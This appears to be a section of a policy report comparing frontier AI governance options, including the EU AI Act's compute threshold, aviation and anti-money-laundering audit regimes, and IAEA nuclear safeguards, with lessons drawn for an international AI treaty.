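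A compute threshold determines who falls into the second group. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold and the enforcer are the same in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

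The rules below the level of the Act are much less uniform. The main guide to compliance is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for providers of the most advanced models to write a safety and security framework. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code prescribes the framework's structure, including measurable risk tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk, but gives too little guidance on turning that structure into a working system. Two companies could both complete every part of the framework and still set different thresholds for unacceptable risk.

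Even the Code's organisational rules need interpretation. One of its commitments requires providers to assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) mainly explains that one measure, using a legal analysis and a detailed checklist. It came out in October 2026, almost three months after enforcement began.

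Technical standards were supposed to supply more of the detail. In EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one written by a European standards body at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, benefits from a presumption that it complies with the matching legal duty. The Code of Practice does not give companies that protection. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes how slowly the standards have arrived:

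| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| May 2026 | The EU adopts a law postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because standards are missing |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
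| December 2027 and August 2028 | The postponed rules are due to apply |

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The EU therefore began enforcing its frontier AI rules with a common threshold, set of duties and regulator, but no common test.

This has mostly shifted discretion rather than removed it. Member states have very little say over how the EU supervises frontier models, while developers still choose much of the method. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, which complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That will take more people than the Commission had at the start, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan noted.

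The European record is fairly good evidence that states can agree on a common trigger and give a central body real powers. It is also evidence that agreeing on detailed methods takes longer than the politics allow, even among close allies. Worldwide negotiations would probably be slower.

### A threshold that ages

The compute threshold is the most uniform part of the EU system, but critics object that computing power is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what governments care about. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. If the amount needed halved every year (an invented rate), a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is well below the EU's threshold, and would be just as dangerous.

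A training threshold does not count the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in a since-revoked US executive order imposes any duty based on that use. Developers can also stay below the threshold by building on existing models.

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Training budgets have grown, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also miss more of the models that were trained more efficiently.

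Experts disagree about which way a threshold should move. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. Many of the treaty proposals focus more on the risk that efficiency gains will let dangerous models fall below it, which is a reason to lower it. Both positions can be right because they give the threshold different purposes. A threshold meant to supervise whoever is in the lead should rise as the leading models use more compute, while one meant to catch any model that can help make a biological weapon should fall as that capability requires less compute. The AI Act takes the first approach. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives the Act's definition as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

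Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that compute is a proxy, but argue that the alternatives are worse as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards, when someone may already have stolen it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs, and adds that tests for known dangers cannot detect unknown ones. On this view, a threshold is needed only to select models for closer examination. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since testers can clear them, but dangerous models below the threshold still go unexamined.

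The AI Act has a partial remedy for models that its compute threshold misses. The Commission can place them under the stricter duties because of their capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this with ESM3, a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. This power makes the system safer but less uniform, because the outcome depends on an official's judgement of a particular model. The regulator also has to know that the model exists and what it can do.

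Another reply is to keep revising the number. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could adjust it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing power than earlier models needed. Other researchers have proposed reviewing it every year or every couple of months. Regular revision would account for more efficient training, but not for capability that developers add after training, unless the rule also specified how to count it.

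Researchers disagree about whether a computing-power threshold should include the computing power used to improve a model after its main training run. Two states that counted differently would have different rules even if they set the same threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime can independently verify, by technical means, the amounts that developers report. Reports from cloud companies and Belfield's chip registry are meant to fill that gap, although some of the hardware they would rely on needs more research.

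*Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new law. Yet Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and the Commission had not committed to one. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the number in force. Part of the difficulty is that companies planning a training run want to know the rules in advance. The conditional treaty would make the safety institutes responsible for revisions. They could probably act faster, but governments would have to accept a number that their own ministers and parliaments had never approved.

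## The case for common rules with audits of each state's system

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body audits each state's regulator. This suits governments that distrust one another's promises but do not want foreign inspectors inside their AI companies. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, visit facilities directly, and in data protection the EU decides by itself whether another country's rules protect people well enough.

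### How certification would work

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to run such a system. The IAIO would cover all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. It would write standards with national regulators and consult companies and academics, because a few private firms hold most of the expertise. It would set a minimum standard only where states broadly agreed that one was needed.

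Trager and colleagues give an example set of licences that every certified state would have to require. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and another for itself as a company. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could lose it by renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. A company that avoided its regulator would therefore still have to find a data centre operator willing to risk its licence.

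To certify a state, the IAIO would check that it had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also check whether the state's system achieved a defined set of outcomes. Each state could choose its own regulatory mechanism. A state that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, but would still have to punish violations itself.

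Trade would depend on the certificate. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other AI products to those states. These exports would require certification, but a government could still withhold chips from a certified rival. Belfield's chip agreement relies on a similar export condition. The import ban would give some leverage to countries that make no chips but have large markets.

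In a stronger version, a state would have to enact these trade restrictions to earn its own certificate. Each state would normally prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator, but a certified state that kept trading with an uncertified one would now risk losing access to other certified states' markets. States would therefore enforce the restrictions by default. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would need more political will to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

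They expect states to join for several reasons. Members would keep access to one another's markets and gain some assurance about the AI they import. Poorer states could share the cost of monitoring. States with frontier developers could keep international staff away from their companies' secrets, because only the national regulator would deal with the companies. These states might also get reserved seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear states do at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

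The import ban would be hard to enforce because customs officers can't tell which model helped design a pump, whereas airports can easily identify an aircraft's country of registration. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They are more confident about the law, arguing that trade agreements allow restrictions that protect safety or essential security, provided they are not disguised protectionism. An agreed international standard would help a country defend its restrictions on those grounds, although they concede that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

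### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for air transport. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets out general duties, and the treaty's annexes contain the technical detail. The annexes include standards, which states must either follow or formally depart from, and recommended practices, which are merely desirable.

ICAO can amend an annex without a new treaty. Its Council, a group of states elected by the full membership, adopts the amendment by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of member states register their disapproval. A state that doesn't respond counts as consenting, so a few slow governments can't keep an outdated rule in place.

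States accept this partly because they can opt out. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. If a standard is amended, the state has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members, which must recognise the state's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if its requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. States cannot opt out over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply.

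An AI agreement could copy this combination. For instance, it might let states file differences on penalties or the format of safety documents, but not on testing whether models can help people develop biological weapons. States would keep much of the discretion that supporters of shared outcomes want, and other states could see each departure.

A state might still neglect its duties without filing anything, so ICAO also audits its members. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* examines whether a state has implemented the critical elements of a safety oversight system "effectively and consistently". An audit covers eight areas, including legislation, personnel licensing and aircraft operations, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025). Auditors ask a standard set of questions, and the state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.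 ICAO publishes the scores.

The worldwide average was 69.8% in 2025, according to the trade publication Aviación al Día. Regulators persistently struggled to resolve known safety problems, keep enough qualified technical staff and carry out inspections. These are failures of practice more than of law, and AI regulators, who compete with very rich companies for staff, would probably have them too.

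Scores can change quickly. BusinessDay reported that Nigeria scored 67.1% in 2016 and 70% in 2023. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports a score of 91.45% after an ICAO visit in April 2026 and attributes the rise to a root-cause analysis and an ICAO-approved plan of corrections. The improvement may well be real, but a government that knows the questions in advance can also raise its score by working through them one by one, and the score does not measure how many crashes the regulator prevents.

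Auditors can declare a "significant safety concern" if they find that a state is not adequately overseeing its aviation industry. As ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains, this does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. An AI auditor could similarly conclude that a state would fail to notice a dangerous model, without having to show that one exists.

Trager and colleagues describe how national authorities enforce ICAO's standards, since ICAO does not ban airlines itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of foreign regulators and can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. The EU and China have related policies, and Chinese law recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. Rival powers can therefore use the same standard while making their own decisions about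 access.

Trager and colleagues cite aviation's safety record as evidence that the system works: civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The fall is weak evidence for audits because aircraft and navigation improved enormously over those 75 years, and ICAO began its universal audits only in 1999.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Experts from other governments assess each country and give it two sets of grades.

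The first set measures technical compliance, meaning whether the country has the laws and powers required by each of FATF's 40 recommendations. The grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. The second set measures effectiveness against 11 outcomes, such as whether authorities understand the country's risks and act on them. Those grades are high, substantial, moderate and low. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* states that the country must demonstrate that its measures work.

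A country can do well on the first set and badly on the second. FATF (2022) compared the two sets for 120 jurisdictions. The table gives the share of ratings in the top two grades.

| Group or subject | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other countries, assessed by regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |
| Tracing who owns companies, all jurisdictions | 52% | 9% |

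Overall technical compliance had been just 36% in 2012, so the audits probably helped persuade governments to change their laws. They did much less to make those laws work. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their assessment of money-laundering risks less than a year before the assessors visited, which often left too little time to act on it.

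The table overstates the gap somewhat. FATF updated the technical grades when countries fixed their laws after an assessment, but did not update the effectiveness grades. The share of countries in the top two grades on the recommendation about assessing risks, for example, rose from about half to 75% with these updates. Some countries may also have become more effective without their grades changing. Even so, 97% of the countries had low or moderate effectiveness in preventing money laundering in the private sector, and outdated grades are unlikely to explain all of that.

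These ratings run only to December 2021. FATF began a new round of assessments in 2024 and published the round's first two reports in December 2025 (FATF, 2026). The round is too recent to provide a comparable worldwide average.

Poor grades can put a country on a public list. Under the rules of the previous round, FATF reviewed a country for listing if, for example, it fell below the top two grades on at least 20 recommendations, or on at least nine outcomes with two or more of those rated low. A country with excellent laws could face review because of poor grades on outcomes alone. FATF has since revised the process to focus on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system.

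The "grey list" is for countries that have committed to fixing serious weaknesses by agreed deadlines, under closer monitoring. Monaco joined it in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026) and left on 30 October 2026 along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 2022, FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the necessary changes and left the process. That is a good record for getting governments to complete action plans, though Trager and colleagues caution that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure.

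FATF keeps a separate "black list", which still included Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF calls on other states to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and extra checks to business with Myanmar. Exclusion seems to work better on countries that depend on foreign banks than on those already under heavy sanctions.

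National governments decide what a listing means in practice. Since 30 June 2026, British law has automatically required extra checks only for business with countries on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). British firms must still make these checks wherever they find a high risk, but grey-listing alone no longer triggers them. The EU has the power to identify high-risk countries for itself, as the European Commission explains in *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*. States that share an auditor may therefore respond differently to a bad grade, unless the agreement also fixes the response, as Trager and colleagues' stronger version would.

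### Would it work for AI?

Almost every country has aviation and finance industries, but few have frontier AI developers to regulate, so most countries would be easy to certify. This makes the system cheaper, since the IAIO could concentrate on a handful of regulators, but it also makes qualified auditors hard to find. FATF draws its assessors from other governments, but many frontier AI experts work for the developers or for a rival state.

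The auditors would also need agreed criteria. States have no AI equivalent of FATF's 11 outcomes, and Ho and colleagues name rapidly changing risks as a key challenge for any international body that sets AI standards. Audits could begin with what auditors can already check, such as whether a regulator has the legal power to stop a release and enough staff to evaluate a model. FATF started similarly and introduced separate effectiveness grades only in 2013. But its results suggest that AI audits limited to laws and powers would certify many regulators that don't do the job well.

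Auditors will find it hard to judge a regulator's effectiveness from only a few cases. Suppose a regulator wrongly clears one dangerous model in five. If auditors re-examined five of the dangerous models it had assessed, they would find no mistake about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. They would need 14 such models to bring that chance below 5%, and few regulators would see so many between audits. Accident statistics would help even less. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, yet accident rates fell that year while deaths rose, according to EASA's *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety* (2026). Even with that much data, a few rare disasters can dominate a year's figures.

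Auditors could create more cases by submitting models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous and checking whether the regulator caught them, much as airports test security staff with fake weapons. This would also ease a conflict between auditing and secrecy in the proposal. Trager and colleagues rely on the national regulator as a "firewall" that keeps companies' secrets from international staff, but auditors can't judge whether a regulator was right to clear a company's model without learning a good deal about it. Auditors would already know that the planted models were dangerous, so they could test the regulator without learning any company's secrets. The method would work only if the regulator could not distinguish planted models from real ones, and it would not test for dangers nobody had thought of.

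Audits can also be too infrequent for AI. FATF's new round of assessments runs on a six-year cycle, which FATF describes as shorter than before. On that schedule, a state audited when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would not be due again until late 2028. AI would need something closer to ICAO's programme, which supplements full audits with requests for information and shorter visits. Even ICAO's programme depends on states' cooperation. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO carried out 97 activities under it, including workshops, and postponed ten at the request of the states concerned.

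A large state might ignore a bad grade. If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, every country that enforced the decision would lose access to many of the best models and might also lose access to American chips. In aviation, the pressure usually falls on the country being audited, because a small country's airlines need to fly to large markets more than those markets need the airlines.

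FATF's dealings with the United States are not encouraging. In 2016 it gave the country its lowest grade for tracing who owns companies, but did not put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. The next year, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the law's reporting duty. The low grade may have contributed to the law, but it did not prevent the exemption.

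Supporters can reply that large states also have something to lose. American and Chinese developers want foreign customers, and might lobby their own governments to meet the standard if a coalition of countries with a large combined market made certification a condition of sale. Each member would have to accept worse or more expensive AI for a time. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could start and admit others later. Its members could share information more easily, but outsiders might see the standards as less legitimate, and a group without China would have the same gap as Belfield's agency.

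## Can compliance be checked if each state uses its own methods? Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States do much of the daily work under their own laws, while IAEA inspectors audit the state's regulator and measure the material themselves. Safeguards therefore offer more than 50 years of evidence on whether outsiders can verify an outcome without dictating every method.

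### Who counts and who checks

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The terms come from a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Under it, each state sets up its own system of accounting for nuclear material and chooses which ministry runs it and which penalties support it. The system must include, among other things, measurements of the material that enters and leaves each site, estimates of their accuracy, physical stocktaking and regular reports.

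The IAEA then verifies the state's findings with its own measurements. It must make full use of the national system, avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily and take account of how effective it is.

INFCIRC/153 also sets the outcome, "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but gives no figure for "timely" or "significant". The IAEA supplies both figures, so it could revise them without renegotiating every agreement. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Its timeliness goals depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon components if it had already prepared everything else.

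| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Standard timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
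| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA's goals for detection time vary by state. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

### The material balance

Inspectors compare the material a plant should have with the material it does have. Suppose a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left, but the operator measures only 370 kg.

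Unaccounted material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

= (300 + 8,000 − 7,900) − 370 = 30 kg

The missing 30 kg is nearly four significant quantities, but a 1% measurement error on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore cannot tell from the balance alone whether the plant has lost nothing or someone has taken enough plutonium for several bombs.

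Inspectors could investigate only large shortfalls, but would then miss small diversions. Suppose the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. The table shows how often they would catch a diversion.

| Plutonium diverted in a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
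| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg (33 significant quantities) | 95% |

A diversion of one significant quantity would barely raise the chance of an alarm. To have a 95% chance of detecting it at the same false-alarm rate, the plant would have to cut its measurement error to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium it handles in a year.

More frequent balances help inspectors detect a sudden theft. If the same 1% error applied to each month's 667 kg, inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing a loss of 22 kg in a single month. A thief who took 0.7 kg a month would still probably escape notice. Twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would also produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years.

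Real plants have had this problem. Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant* (2003) reported that Japan's Tokaimura plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than initially estimated. The shortfall was about 3% of the total and more than 25 significant quantities. An official blamed it mostly on poor measurement and miscalculation. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* points out that yearly discrepancies below one significant quantity can add up to more than one over several years.

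The 8,000 kg in the example comes from Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002), which gave it as the annual output of the much larger plant at Rokkasho. Greenpeace warned that inspectors there would be unable to detect the loss of tens of kilograms a year. Rokkasho was still not operating in January 2023, when SRS Watch (2023), an American watchdog group, put its design output at 6,600 kg.

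Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA supplements accounting with containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras. Inspectors at a large plant can also monitor its tanks and analyse samples in an on-site laboratory. These measures make diversion harder, because a thief would have to get past the cameras as well as the accounts, but they do not produce a figure to compare with the 8 kg goal.

Critics doubt that the combination is enough. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) argued that inspectors still could not be confident of detecting in time the removal of enough material for many bombs. The project therefore wanted to stop enrichment and reprocessing from spreading to more countries, instead of trying to inspect them better.

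States can therefore agree on a uniform goal without being able to measure whether they have met it. The 8 kg figure is the same in every country, but at a very large plant neither the state nor the IAEA can prove by accounting that it has been met. An AI threshold could have the same weakness. If a treaty had set a doubling threshold, regulators could not have reliably applied it after a trial as inconclusive as the one by Hong and colleagues, even though the number itself was precise.

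### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors also cannot use a material balance to detect material that a state never declares. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement when inspectors uncovered its secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly to check declared material. The IAEA acknowledges that the system had focused mainly on what states declared.

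The IAEA could make some improvements under existing agreements, but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can accept to grant that authority. A state that accepts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

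Each state then had to decide whether to join. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list for the end of 2024, shows how much the delays varied. Australia signed in September 1997 and brought its protocol into force that December. Armenia also signed in September 1997 but did not bring its protocol into force until 2004. Algeria won the board's approval in 2004, signed in 2018 and still had no protocol in force at the end of 2024.

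According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force by 30 June 2025, 28 years after its board approved the model protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024.

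An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only the data centres states declared would repeat the original mistake of nuclear safeguards. Correcting it later could be slow, because each government could refuse the new powers. Governments would probably not accept new inspections through the procedure ICAO uses to amend its annexes, so the treaty should let inspectors look for undeclared sites from the start.

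### Judging states individually

The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA much more varied information, which inspectors could not assess with one formula. The IAEA now plans its work for each state as a whole, which it calls the state-level approach. Its analysts identify the technically plausible ways that state could acquire enough material for a weapon. For example, a state might divert declared used fuel, secretly reprocess it and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The IAEA then focuses its inspections on the steps it most needs to detect.

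States can earn fewer inspections if the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. It then draws a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, reports that 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol received this conclusion for 2024, while the IAEA was still evaluating 61 others. The IAEA applied integrated safeguards, which can reduce routine inspections, in 71 of the 75.

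Russia and some other governments complained in the early 2010s that the state-level approach could lead to unequal treatment. Two states with identical reactors might face different inspections because IAEA officials trusted one more than the other, or had received intelligence about one of them from a rival. Supporters reply that the IAEA uses the same process and pursues the same general objectives everywhere, and that different nuclear industries need different inspections. The glossary says that the analysis excludes judgements about whether a state intends to build a weapon.

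That answers the charge of political bias well, but analysts must still judge which routes are plausible, how long each step would take and how much a state's past cooperation should count. Not everyone agrees that fewer routine checks are wise, either. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warns the IAEA against pursuing integrated safeguards at the expense of better accounting at declared plants.

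The largest inequality is in the NPT. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have nuclear weapons and accept safeguards only under voluntary offers. According to JAEA, the IAEA's conclusion for these five states in 2024 covered only ten selected facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* adds that India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular material and facilities. The states with the most advanced weapons programmes therefore face the fewest checks. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, it would largely exempt the United States and China, where most notable models come from.

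Countries with little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. This saves effort where there is almost nothing to inspect, but the original version left the IAEA unable to check that a country still had so little. The agency revised its standard text in 2005 and has since had to persuade states one by one to change their protocols. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had protocols based on the original text. Saudi Arabia kept its protocol while building a research reactor and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

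AI rules could similarly exempt countries with no frontier developers or large data centres. The exemption would need to end automatically when a country acquired either, and inspectors would need the right to check whether it had.

Some states also accept regional inspections. EU countries accept safeguards from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency called ABACC, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. The IAEA uses the work of both systems but draws its own conclusions. ABACC is the more encouraging example for AI because Argentina and Brazil were nuclear rivals when they founded it in 1991. They began inspecting each other without first adopting the same domestic rules.

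### Iran since 2025

Iran shows what happens when a state stops giving inspectors access. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a board resolution of 12 June, found Iran in non-compliance after it had failed for years to explain undeclared material and activities at several locations. The German broadcaster DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution and 11 countries abstained. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the strikes. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

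The main worry is Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which was 440.9 kg according to the IAEA's last figure. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) explains that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By mid-November 2026, they had not done so for 17 months. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had planned to visit on the day the strikes began.

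Diplomacy has not restored access. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the IAEA and Iran agreed on a process for resuming safeguards at the bombed sites, but that Iran cancelled it after the agency's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran in November 2025. A new war began on 28 February 2026. The board's resolution of 10 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), stated that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material.

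Iran argues that its attackers caused the problem. *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports Iran's view that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" under continuing attack. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA later said blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect.

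The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. The attacks ended the previous level of access, but they do not explain the undeclared material, which the board had condemned before the first strike.

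Because the units are common, governments that disagree about who is to blame can still see how much uranium is unverified and how long overdue the checks are. If Iran had agreed only to "responsible management" of its uranium, these governments would also be arguing about whether it had broken a rule.

But the IAEA cannot force a state to admit its inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot impose sanctions. Russia and China, which voted against the June 2025 resolution, both have a veto on the council. An AI inspectorate would face a similar limit if its findings needed the approval of the powers it inspected.

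### Nuclear safety

Governments set up a much looser system for preventing reactor accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force in 1996, covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. It sets goals for siting, design, operation and emergency planning, and requires each state to separate its nuclear regulator effectively from bodies that promote nuclear power. States write reports every three years, question one another about them and discuss them at review meetings. The convention does not prescribe reactor designs or give the IAEA a right to inspect plants.

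Japan had been through four of these reviews when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The wave was more than twice as high as the plant was designed to withstand. It knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention requires regulation to be kept separate from promotion. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

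Peer review had failed to correct a weakness in the regulator that was visible from its place in the government. Deciding what height of tsunami to prepare for was a harder problem, since no treaty could set one height for every coast. A treaty could have specified how rare an event a plant must withstand, or a common method for estimating the danger, which would have made Japan's assumptions easier for foreigners to challenge.

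Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention after the accident. It would have required new plants to prevent accidents and limit any long-term contamination outside the site, and owners to upgrade existing plants towards the same goal. The United States and some other governments opposed it, partly because ratification could have taken years and left countries under different rules. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding. It calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants and improvements that are "reasonably practicable", which leaves each state considerable discretion. The EU had already made a similar objective binding on its members in 2014.

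Safety and safeguards differ in several other ways, so the comparison does not show that detailed rules work and shared goals fail. A government usually wants its reactors to be safe, because an accident would harm its own people first, whereas a government that diverts plutonium does so deliberately and tries to hide it. Friendly questions from other regulators may help an honest but careless government, but they will not stop a dishonest one. Safeguards also deal with material that inspectors can weigh, while reactor safety depends on the design, location and management of each plant. States also have stronger reasons to punish a neighbour that is secretly making a bomb than one whose regulator is too close to industry.

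AI oversight has to deal with both carelessness and deliberate concealment. If a company tests its model badly, it may just be careless, and its government may welcome advice from foreign experts. A government that secretly trains a dangerous model for military use will not welcome such advice. Peer review might help in the first case, but the second requires inspectors who can look for things that a state has not declared.

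### Chips, weights and the limits of the analogy

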